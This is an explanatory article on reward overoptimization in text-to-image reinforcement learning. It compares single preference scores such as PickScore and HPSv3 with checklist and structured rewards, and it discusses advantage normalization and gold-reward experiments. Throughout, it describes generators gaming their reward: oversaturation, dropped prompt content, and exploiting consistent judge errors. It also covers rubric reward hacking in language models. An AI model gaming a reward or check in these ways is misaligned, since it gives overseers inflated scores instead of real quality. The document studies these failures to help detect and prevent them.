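# Do structured image rewards resist overoptimization better than single preference scores?

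## Image rewards, and how training on them goes wrong

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, often 40 or 50, guided by the prompt at each step. A developer first trains the network on a huge collection of captioned images, which teaches it to imitate the good and bad pictures alike. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, point out that developers often don't want an exact match to the images on the web, because people prefer attractive pictures to typical ones.

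In a second stage of training, a separate scoring model therefore rates the generator's own images, and an optimizer uses this rating as a reward, adjusting the generator to produce more images like those that rate highly. The images improve at first, but eventually the ratings keep rising while the images get worse, because the scoring model only approximates the judgment of the people who will look at them. To address this, much recent work replaces the single rating with a structured reward, such as several scores or a checklist. Whether structured rewards resist this problem better depends a good deal on how the training uses them.

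### The training loop

Suppose the prompt is "a fox asleep on a red sofa". The generator draws several images for it, each from different starting noise. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images from rival generators. At every training step, the team draws 24 small images for each of 48 prompts, using only 10 denoising steps per image. The scoring model then gives each image a number.

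What the optimizer uses, though, is an image's standing among the other images for the same prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, compute this group-relative advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of image $i$ and $G$ is the number of images in the group. Four foxes with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so their advantages come to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The optimizer changes the generator's weights slightly, so that images like the last two become more probable and images like the first two less so. Then the loop starts again with new prompts and new images, for anything from a hundred steps to several thousand.

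This formula uses only the differences between rewards within the group. If the four rewards had been 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, the advantages would have been exactly the same, even though the images' scores barely differed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this magnification of negligible differences as one cause of problems in image generators. Ban and colleagues divide by the spread of the whole batch instead of the group, which should reduce the effect when a group's scores are close together.

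### Three optimizers

The most direct way to adjust the generator skips the group comparison. If the scoring model is a differentiable network, the gradient of the score gives the change in each pixel that would raise it, and backpropagation carries this gradient through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced an early version called ReFL. Clark and colleagues then backpropagated through the entire sampling process, and found that going back through only the last few steps worked better. Direct backpropagation learns from far fewer images than reinforcement learning does, but it needs a differentiable reward, and a count of yes-or-no answers isn't differentiable.

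Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues' method, needs only the reward's numerical value. It treats the denoising steps as a chain of decisions with a single reward at the end. A flow-matching model normally has no randomness after its starting noise, which leaves the optimizer little to explore, so Liu and colleagues add a controlled amount of noise at each step without changing the model's overall distribution of images. The optimizer can then compute each step's probability and raise or lower it according to the finished image's advantage. Every step behind an image receives the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed.

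*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains on finished images without the chain. It converts each image's reward into a weight $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image at its group's average. It then adds noise to the image again, as in ordinary diffusion training, and applies two losses. One, with weight $r$, pulls the generator toward the image, and the other, with weight $1-r$, pushes it away. Zheng and colleagues report training up to 25 times faster than with Flow-GRPO. *DiffusionART* (2026), which proposes a successor to both methods, finds that Flow-GRPO assigns credit poorly among its steps and that DiffusionNFT becomes unstable without careful tuning of the running average of the generator's weights on which it relies.

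### One score learned from pairs

The most common reward is a scalar preference score, a single number that a model trained on human choices between images assigns to a prompt and an image. PickScore is the standard example. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where people typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked the better one or declared a tie. They trained PickScore on more than half a million of these examples, starting from CLIP, an existing network that turns text and images into vectors. The score is the inner product of the prompt and image vectors, multiplied by a learned constant.

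Nobody in this procedure gives an image a mark out of ten, so the scores have to come out of the choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. If images A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person in fact made.

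If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picked A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picked B. After a vote for B, training raises B's score and lowers A's, with more force than it applies after a vote for A. A vote for A still widens the gap between the scores. If the gap grows from 1.0 to 2.0, the predicted probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Kirstain and colleagues write their loss as a divergence between the person's choice and the predicted probabilities, which lets them include ties. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a newer preference scorer, shows that the two forms reduce to the same pairwise logistic loss.

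The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A high score means that the image would probably beat others of the kind that voters saw. The data also don't record why people voted as they did. One person may have picked an image of a fox for its fur and another for the colour of the sofa, but both votes get the same label. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) argues more generally that Bradley-Terry scorers track broad human preference but conflate visual appeal with how well an image follows the prompt.

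Reward models trained on more votes, with larger networks, still return one number per image. ImageReward was trained on 137,000 comparisons by experts. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on about five million votes from the Arena leaderboard, using a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model in place of CLIP.

### Rewards with parts

A structured reward is built from several separate judgments, written reasoning, or a map of the image's faults, even if the result is a single number. The simplest kind scores each quality separately. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) combines HPS, a preference score, with Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the image contains the things named in the prompt. For the fox prompt, the HPS score would depend mainly on how the image looks, and the detector's score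 on whether it contains a fox and a sofa.

A checklist reward comes from answers to explicit questions. Before training, Ban and colleagues have a language model break each prompt into yes-or-no questions. During training, a vision-language model answers them for each image, and the reward is the fraction of applicable questions answered yes. For the fox, the questions might be "Is there a fox?", "Is it asleep?", "Is there a sofa?", "Is the sofa red?" and "Is the fox on the sofa?" The questions form a tree, so if the image has no sofa, the question about its colour doesn't apply. Ban and colleagues prepared 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts, about 18 each. They also prepared a second checklist of 26,000 questions about things that should be absent, such as extra objects in an image meant to be minimalist.

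Reasoning reward models write an analysis of the image before they give a score or verdict. Hong and colleagues describe UnifiedReward in similar terms, as a vision-language model fine-tuned to produce scores through comprehensive analyses. ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues built, also uses a vision-language model but is not a reasoning reward model, because it produces no written analysis. It prompts the model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the reward.

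Finally, a dense reward locates what is right or wrong in the image or along the generation steps. For a fox with five legs, a fault map would mark the extra leg and leave the sofa unmarked. Wang and colleagues cite FinPercep-RM, a reward model that identifies localized defects, as one remedy for global scores that fail to penalize a distortion in one part of the image.

### Overoptimization and its symptoms

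Wang and colleagues trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. They write $r^*$ for what developers want and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward they train on. Early in training, the two tend to rise together. Strong optimization then moves the generator toward kinds of images that were rare in the scoring model's training data. For these images, the score depends almost entirely on surface features that used to accompany quality, and the generator can produce those features without making good images.

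The literature often uses "overoptimization" and "reward hacking" as synonyms, but here they mean different things. Overoptimization occurs when the training reward keeps rising while real image quality stalls or falls. Ban and colleagues saw this when they trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone. Reward hacking is a specific behaviour that raises the generator's reward without improving its images, such as increasing colour saturation. A developer who looks only at the training reward will notice neither problem, because the reward keeps rising.

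The symptoms themselves are mostly visible to the eye.

| Symptom | What it looks like | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Oversaturation | Vivid, unrealistic colours and showy backgrounds | Hong and colleagues |
| One house style | Cinematic photorealism even where the prompt asks for a storybook illustration | Ban and colleagues |
| Lost diversity | Different starting noise gives nearly identical pictures | Liu and colleagues; Clark and colleagues |
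| Dropped prompt content | Objects or details that the prompt names are missing | Ban and colleagues |
| Unrequested decoration | Generic embellishment; garbled lettering on a napkin when the prompt asked for no text | Ban and colleagues |
| Broken anatomy and structure | Duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets, a human body merged with a bear's head | Hong and colleagues |

The symptoms depend partly on the reward. Hong and colleagues associate oversaturation with HPS, and found that training on an object detector produced plain scenes with the objects in the middle. They saw broken structure under every reward they compared. Garbled lettering is visible in a single image, while detecting lost diversity requires several. Ban and colleagues note that style drift is hard to judge without seeing the base model's image for the same prompt.

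### How the parts become one number

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT both take one reward per image, and direct backpropagation follows the gradient of one scalar, so a structured reward has to be reduced to a single number before it reaches the generator. Designs differ in where this happens. A reasoning reward model does it inside the scorer, so the optimizer receives the score but not the reasoning. A checklist usually becomes the fraction of questions passed. With 18 questions, a missing fox then lowers the reward as much as a wrongly coloured cushion, unless the question tree or a set of weights makes the fox count for more. A fault map has to be averaged or summed, which discards the location of the faults, unless the training method can treat regions or steps differently. If the reward consists of separate scores, someone has to choose how to add them.

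That choice can reverse the outcome. Suppose a batch holds two images. Image A is attractive but leaves out half of what the prompt asked for and has garbled lettering in one corner. Its preference score is 3.0 and its checklist score is 0.5. Image B is plain but correct, and scores 1.0 on both. If the developer adds the raw scores, A wins by 3.5 to 2.0 because preference scores span a wider range. Ban and colleagues instead standardize each score separately before adding, which gives A +1 for preference and −1 for the checklist, and B the reverse. Both images now total zero, so training favours neither. Ban and colleagues also use a veto, a rule that cancels an image's positive preference reward when a detector finds a known exploit such as garbled text. The veto lowers A's total to −1 and leaves B's at 0, so training moves the generator toward B.

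## How a single preference score fails, and the argument for splitting it

Since at least 2023, researchers have seen image generators fail when optimized for a single preference score. Some of the causes they found have little to do with using a single score, so splitting the reward won't remove them.

### Early cases of collapse

Clark and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open generator, on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The reward came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network that rates an image's looks from 1 to 10 and ignores the prompt. The images improved at first, but the generator ended up producing very similar images with high ratings.

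Clark and colleagues tried two repairs, and both failed. They first randomly switched off parts of the scorer during training, which might have made it harder to exploit, but the collapse happened even when they switched off 95% at a time. They then added a reward for differences between images in the same batch. This made the images more varied, but their aesthetic scores dropped and some came out overly stylized.

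Clark and colleagues also trained on PickScore and HPSv2. These are preference scores in a stricter sense than an aesthetic predictor, because they learn from choices between images for the same prompt. Each scorer gave the animals a different look, and HPSv2 made them more colourful and less like photographs. A longer run used a weighted sum of all three scores. The base model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time, and the trained model almost always did. But the trained model also added too much detail when a prompt asked for a simple drawing. Adding scores together can't correct a bias that they share, and apparently none of these three penalized the extra detail enough.

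The scorer may be only part of the cause. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the same generator on the same aesthetic predictor with several optimizers, then compared images that had the same random seed and an aesthetic score of about 7. DDPO, an early reinforcement-learning method, and AlignProp, which backpropagates the reward, both produced pictures with a saturated style and similar backgrounds and sunlight. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which estimates a separate reward for each denoising step, produced more varied pictures at the same score.

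The winning method's inventors made this comparison, but their method also came out ahead on scorers they had not used in training. They also found that DDPO trained faster with 100 updates per round than with 2, but overoptimized more. So raising the same reward to the same level can do more or less damage depending on the optimizer.

### What preference scorers favour

Newer scorers show the same pattern. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports on training with a learned preference reward, using PickScore as the held-out reward. Both scores rose early in training, but in long runs PickScore stalled or fell. The generator sometimes added people the prompt didn't mention, and it drifted toward anime when the prompt didn't ask for realism. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) also shows an unrequested person in an image from an HPSv3-trained generator.

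The people seem to appear because of the scorer, since *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* found that its reward model gave higher scores to images with humans in them. HPSv3 shows a related bias. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found a correlation of 0.35 between HPSv3's scores for real portrait photographs and human ratings of the faces' beauty. Because the photographs were real, the correlation can't be explained by attractive faces being better rendered, as it might be with generated portraits.

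A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to only about 12% of the variance in the scores. This may not matter much to someone who uses HPSv3 to rank finished images, but an optimizer can exploit even a weak bias at every training step.

### Text matching and rich images

A scorer can also misjudge images that are better than those it learned from. Many scorers start from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and a caption mentions only a small part of what a good picture shows. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), argue that text matching therefore penalizes rich images. They approximate CLIP's score for an image $v$ and a prompt $t$ as

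$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\bigl(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\bigr)}}$$

where $I(t)$ is the information in the prompt, $I(v;t)$ is the information that image and prompt share, and $I(v|t)$ is whatever the image adds, such as texture and atmosphere.

Suppose the fox prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture shares 3 of them and adds 1, so it scores $3/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 0.75$. A richer picture shares 3.5 and adds 5.5, so it scores $3.5/\sqrt{4 \cdot 9} = 0.58$. The richer picture covers more of the prompt but scores lower. CLIP computes the angle between two vectors, so this formula is at best an idealization, and the argument needs measurements to support it.

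Ba and colleagues took pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic in which a person had already chosen the better one. A language model wrote a more detailed version of each prompt, and a strong generator drew a third image from it. The team then counted how often each scorer ranked the third image above the one the person had chosen. CLIP did so 53% of the time, barely above chance, ImageReward 58%, HPSv2 72% and PickScore 75%.

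Nobody voted on the third image. Ba and colleagues labelled it the best because of how they had made it, so a scorer that ranks another image higher isn't necessarily wrong. PickScore's ranking matched the human choice in 75% of the original pairs, so it seems to do no worse with rich images than with ordinary ones. The argument applies well to plain text matching but much less to PickScore.

Training produces similar results. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a far stronger generator than version 1.4, on each scorer by backpropagation. They then tested it on GenEval, which checks images for the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. With CLIP as the reward, the generator broke down and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. With PickScore, it fell only to 0.66, mostly from losses in colour (0.80 to 0.74) and in giving the right colour to the right object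 (0.55 to 0.48), while PickScore and the aesthetic score rose. Training on HPSv2 or ImageReward left the GenEval score roughly unchanged.

Ba and colleagues propose two scorers, one that doesn't penalize extra detail and another that looks only at the image, and multiply them into a combined reward. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the generator trained on the combined reward to the one trained on PickScore 71% of the time, and preferred the generator trained on the image-only scorer to the PickScore one 62% of the time. Against the base model, the figures were 67% for the combined reward and 71% for the image-only scorer. So the combined reward didn't consistently do better than the image-only scorer.

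### Small gaps, large advantages

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute overoptimization to the step between the scorer and the generator. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching generator, with Flow-GRPO, using HPSv2 as the reward. The score kept rising, but around training step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward instead, the images grew unnaturally dark.

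Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to Flow-GRPO's advantage formula, which magnifies negligible score differences by making the gradient inversely proportional to the spread of a group's scores. Images for the same prompt look alike and get nearly the same score, so the magnified differences may be only noise or a small bias in the scorer. Wang and colleagues call the result an illusory advantage. Consistent with this explanation, HPSv2's scores cluster more tightly than UnifiedReward's, and HPSv2 failed sooner.

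To fix this, they replaced the score with a win rate. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. To test the effect of changing only the form of the reward, they also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. They measured prompt-following on UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts with one to five explicit test points each, and used three other scorers as held-out rewards.

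| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.81 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward, score | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, score turned into win rate | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge, win rate | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

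Held-out preference scores can rise even when images get worse. In the HPSv2 row, all three scores went up, although the images were oversaturated and followed their prompts less well than before training.

Wang and colleagues conclude that switching from scores to win rates is the key stabilizing factor, and their pictures show much less darkening after this change alone. But the last three rows show that on UniGenBench, the switch accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points between UnifiedReward's score and the pairwise judge. The other 5.1 points came with a different judge, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons about the two images before choosing.

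*Pref-GRPO* normalizes win rates in the same way as scores. If the judge ranks four images without ties, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34, however similar the images are. Any four evenly spaced scores get the same advantages, so win rates can't be reducing the amplification itself.

Strict rankings limit the advantage that one extreme image can get. In a group of eight, the size that Wang and colleagues used, an image that scores far above seven tied images gets an advantage of 2.65 when the scores are used directly, but no more than 1.53 when the images are strictly ranked. This may be why the darkening slowed.

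Whether the amplification happens depends on the code. *CANDOR* (2026) points out that Flow-GRPO's implementation divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.05, four scores between 0.301 and 0.304 get negligible advantages of at most 0.03 in either direction.

Two other papers support this worry for code that does divide by the group's own deviation. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows by derivation that this division can greatly overestimate advantages. It suggests dropping prompts whose images score alike, using scorers that better distinguish between images, or changing the divisor. In language models, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and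 diversity under a Bradley-Terry style reward.

Removing the division calls for more care when a developer adds several rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) tested this on a small language model learning to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The model got the format right 0% of the time without the division and 76% with it. Normalizing each reward separately raised this to 81%.

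Oversaturation may have another cause. At each step, a flow-matching model predicts a velocity, which is the direction and amount the noisy image should change. *NormGuard* (2026) found that reinforcement learning inflates these velocities, and linked the excess to extra brightness and colour in the finished image. Penalizing the inflation during training improved perceptual quality across a range of models, training methods and reward functions. If this explanation is right, some of the oversaturation that people blame on HPSv2 would also appear when a model is trained with a checklist reward.

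### Looks that pay for missing content

The most common argument for splitting the score is that a single number lets gains in looks make up for losses in content. Preference scores do contain some information about content. According to *Arena-T2I Hard*, ImageReward's annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt, and the guidelines for HPSv3's annotators covered both looks and faithfulness. But the model learns from the votes how much weight to give each, and a developer can't look up or change those weights. If most of the votes were based on looks, the model gives content little weight. Ban and colleagues think votes largely fail to capture sparse properties, such as whether an image includes every requested object.

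Two images might each get separate scores for looks and content. Image A is prettier but leaves out half of what the prompt asked for, while image B is plainer but complete.

| | Looks | Content | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Plain average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Image B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A scorer that in effect gives looks a weight of 0.7 scores A higher, and training on it would teach the generator to leave things out. The plain average and the minimum both rank B higher. The two images tie when looks have a weight of 0.625, so a fairly small error in the weighting can reverse which image training favors.

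Real scorers do seem to make this kind of trade. *Position* (2025), a paper on how reward models narrow artistic expression, started with photographs that professionals had deliberately made unattractive and wrote prompts asking for that effect. For each photograph, it also generated an image of the same subject without the effect. HPSv3 scored these generated images significantly higher, although they lacked the effect the prompt requested. In Wang and colleagues' run optimizing for HPSv2, the generator's score for following the requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2, and its GenEval score for drawing the right number of objects fell from 71.6 to 62.8, while its aesthetic score rose.

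With a split score, a model can still trade content for looks if the developer averages the parts. An image with 1.0 for looks and 0.6 for content has the same average as image B. The only difference is that the developer now chooses how much each part counts. In Wang and colleagues' results, for example, adding CLIP's text-matching score to HPSv2 brought prompt-following back to slightly above the base model's level, but their pictures still showed some reward hacking.

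Checklists have the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on language models, shows that when criteria are scored separately, a response can miss a critical one and recover the lost reward from easier ones. On a ten-question list for the fox prompt, a picture without a fox could recover the lost reward with a well-drawn sofa and a correct background. One alternative the paper considers is grouping criteria so that a response gets credit only if it meets every criterion in the group.

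The minimum rules out this kind of compensation, but it also ignores how far the higher mark exceeds the lower one. Image B's minimum is 0.6, its mark for looks, so its perfect content counts no more than a content mark of 0.6 would. An image with 0.65 for both would beat it, despite scoring 0.35 lower on content and only 0.05 higher on looks. Multiplying the two marks, as Ba and colleagues do with their scorers, avoids this result. The product is 0.60 for image B, 0.45 for image A and 0.42 for the image with 0.65 twice. But with multiplication, a large enough gain in looks can still make up for a small loss in content.

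### When every box is ticked

A preference score has no natural stopping point, because some image can always score a little higher, but a checklist reaches its maximum when an image passes every question. If four images of the fox all pass ten questions out of ten, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the optimizer doesn't update the generator on this prompt. If a preference scorer gives the same four images 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304, and the code divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The optimizer then updates the generator as strongly as it would for four images of very different quality.

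Research on language models offers some evidence that checklists run out in this way. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined groups of responses that contributed nothing to training because they all had the same rubric score. The scores nearly always matched because every response had met all the criteria, and almost never because the rubric had rejected every response. The paper treats the lost signal as a failure to repair, since its aim is to keep the model improving, but for someone worried about overoptimization the loss is closer to a safety feature.

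But the protection is weaker than the example suggests. When the images pass almost every question, the same division that amplifies small gaps between preference scores also amplifies the effect of a single answer. If three images pass all ten questions and the fourth passes nine, the advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the judge misread the fourth image, the optimizer pushes the model strongly away from a good image.

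A checklist gives no training signal when all the images in a group score the same, but this helps little once a developer adds a preference score to it. Four images with full marks on the checklist and preference scores from 0.301 to 0.304 have totals from 1.301 to 1.304. Normalizing these totals within the group again produces advantages from −1.34 to +1.34, which now come entirely from the preference score. Standardizing each score over the whole batch, as Ban and colleagues do, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

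A checklist scores only what its questions cover. If its ten questions concern objects and colours, an ugly picture that passes all ten gets a higher reward than a beautiful one that passes nine. While some questions still separate the images, the generator can get worse at lighting, anatomy or variety without losing reward. Once no question separates them, the checklist provides no training signal to correct these losses.

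*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a language model trained on medical questions with a rubric as the reward. Three frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged general quality without the rubric, they preferred the base model's answers on 78.4%. Training had used a strong judge, and the paper attributes the gap mainly to qualities the rubric left out, such as precision and conciseness. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for images, but the same problem can arise with any incomplete list of criteria, and every list of questions about an image leaves something out.

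### Failures a developer can see

Splitting the score also helps the developer see what is changing. If a preference score rises from 0.31 to 0.33, nobody can tell from that number what improved or got worse, but separate answers can show it. In Wang and colleagues' HPSv2 run, three held-out preference scores did not reveal the damage, but a benchmark made of explicit test points did. Its breakdown showed that style and layout had dropped by several points, while world knowledge had hardly changed. A developer who logs the pass rate for each kind of question during training could notice such a drop early and stop the run or change the reward.

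Splitting the score only works if someone looks at the separate answers, because the average of a checklist hides a failing item about as well as a preference score does. The answers, which come from a model, also have to be right. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge behind UniGenBench, agreed with the majority vote of five people on 83% of 400 test points. On a checklist of 18 questions, a judge with that error rate would get about three wrong per image.

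One wrong answer can reverse the training signal. Suppose the judge gives four images 8, 8, 7 and 7 points out of 10. The first image is above the mean of 7.5, so the optimizer makes images like it more probable. If one of its 8 points was a mistake, the true scores are 7, 8, 7 and 7, with a mean of 7.25, and the optimizer should have made images like it less probable. *MetaRubric* (2026) demonstrated this reversal in language models. It deleted the passage that had earned a response credit for a criterion, and found that the judge sometimes still gave the credit. Removing this unearned credit could change the sign of a response's advantage.

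Random errors mostly add noise, which averages out over many images. Consistent errors are worse because the optimizer can exploit them. If the judge returns yes for "Is the fox asleep?" whenever the fox's eyes are hard to see, then blurring the face raises the reward as much as drawing a sleeping fox, and is probably easier. A preference scorer has flaws of this kind too, but a checklist lets the optimizer exploit them one question at a time, and each wrong yes counts as much as a correct one.

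## Setting up a fair comparison between two rewards

To find out whether a particular checklist resists overoptimization better than a particular preference score, a developer has to train the same generator on each and measure what happens to the images. The general arguments for splitting a score can't settle this. A careless test can easily favour the reward on which the generator trains more slowly, or the one that more closely resembles the benchmark.

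### Gold-reward curves

The usual design comes from research on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization without paying people to judge every answer. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with its scores. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained a language model to score well on each smaller model, and scored its answers with the gold model during training.

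The gold score rose and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted both against the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the log ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to an output. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

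$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, the peak is 1.36 and comes at a KL divergence of 7.4. The whole gain is gone at a divergence of about 55.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it out to a divergence of 20, so the better reward model does better on both measures. But two image rewards of different kinds may also differ in $\alpha$, in which case one can have the higher peak while the other falls less.

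*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

### Change only the reward

Both runs should start from the same base model and use the same optimizer, training prompts and KL penalty. The learning rate, the number of images per prompt and the number of denoising steps should match too.

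Identical settings can have different effects if the two rewards have different scales. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every advantage ten times as large, unless the code divides advantages by a standard deviation, which cancels the change. The larger advantages have little effect on the size of the generator's updates under Adam, the algorithm that usually computes them, because Adam rescales gradients by their recent magnitude. But a separate KL penalty of fixed strength then counts for only a tenth as much relative to the reward. If the code instead subtracts the KL penalty from the raw reward, the penalty has more influence when the reward's scores lie close together. Standardizing both rewards before training removes most of this problem.

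A single penalty strength may also favor one reward over the other. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared optimizers by training with a range of penalty strengths and comparing the resulting curves. The same sweep works for rewards.

The scorer behind the reward is harder to hold fixed. A developer who replaces PickScore with a checklist usually also replaces a CLIP network with a much larger vision-language model, so any improvement could come from the larger model. The amount of training data also matters. When Ban and colleagues trained versions of their preference scorer on about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 votes with the same recipe, the generator's win rate against the base model rose with the number of votes. The best control for a checklist is therefore a single overall score from the same vision-language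 model that answers the questions.

### Equal distance as well as equal steps

A weak reward can appear to resist overoptimization just because it has barely changed the generator. If a judge's answers are partly random, the updates from one batch partly cancel those from the next. A checklist also stops producing updates for prompts whose images all pass. After 500 steps, such a reward may have changed the generator only as much as another reward would in 100.

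Comparing runs at equal training steps can be misleading, as experiments with KL penalties show. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking at comparable rewards. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

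These experiments used one reward at a time, so the researchers could line up their runs by its value. Two different rewards offer no such common scale, because a checklist score of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular HPSv3 score. The distance from the base model can serve instead. For a generator that adds Gaussian noise at each step, as in Flow-GRPO, the KL divergence over the whole denoising process is

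$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,t) - \mu_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image at step $t$, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the average next images that the trained and base generators predict from it, and $\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t$ is the variance of the added noise. To estimate the KL divergence, a developer draws images with the trained generator, runs the base model on the same partly denoised images, and adds up the scaled squared differences between the two predictions. Both runs need the same noise settings because the noise variance is in the denominator.

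Distance isn't a perfect measure of optimization either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They advise against using KL to compare different optimizers, which is another reason to keep the optimizer fixed. They also note that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. A noisy reward may therefore move the model further without improving it, and look worse at equal distance than at equal steps. Reporting results at both equal distance and equal steps lets a reader check for this.

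The comparison should also cover a range of distances. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment on language models with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, moving further brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. In this idealized form, ten times as much data extends the useful distance by only about 2.3. If two scorers learned from very different amounts of data, a test at a single distance could catch one before its limit and the other well past it.

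### Choosing a held-out reward

For images, a held-out reward usually replaces the gold model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score was correct by definition, but a held-out reward has its own biases. It is useful only to the extent that those biases differ from the training reward's.

Clark and colleagues used an early version of this test. As an approximate measure of overoptimization, they used PickScore to score images from a generator trained on HPSv2, and they also ran the reverse test. Training on HPSv2 raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it to 0.287, about a fifth as large a gain. The rest of the HPSv2 gain may be partly exploitation and partly a real difference between what the two scorers measure, and the scores alone can't separate these.

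The two scorers also started from the same version of CLIP, OpenCLIP-H, and learned from similar votes. If OpenCLIP-H wrongly associates rich texture with quality, training on either scorer could raise both scores without improving the pictures.

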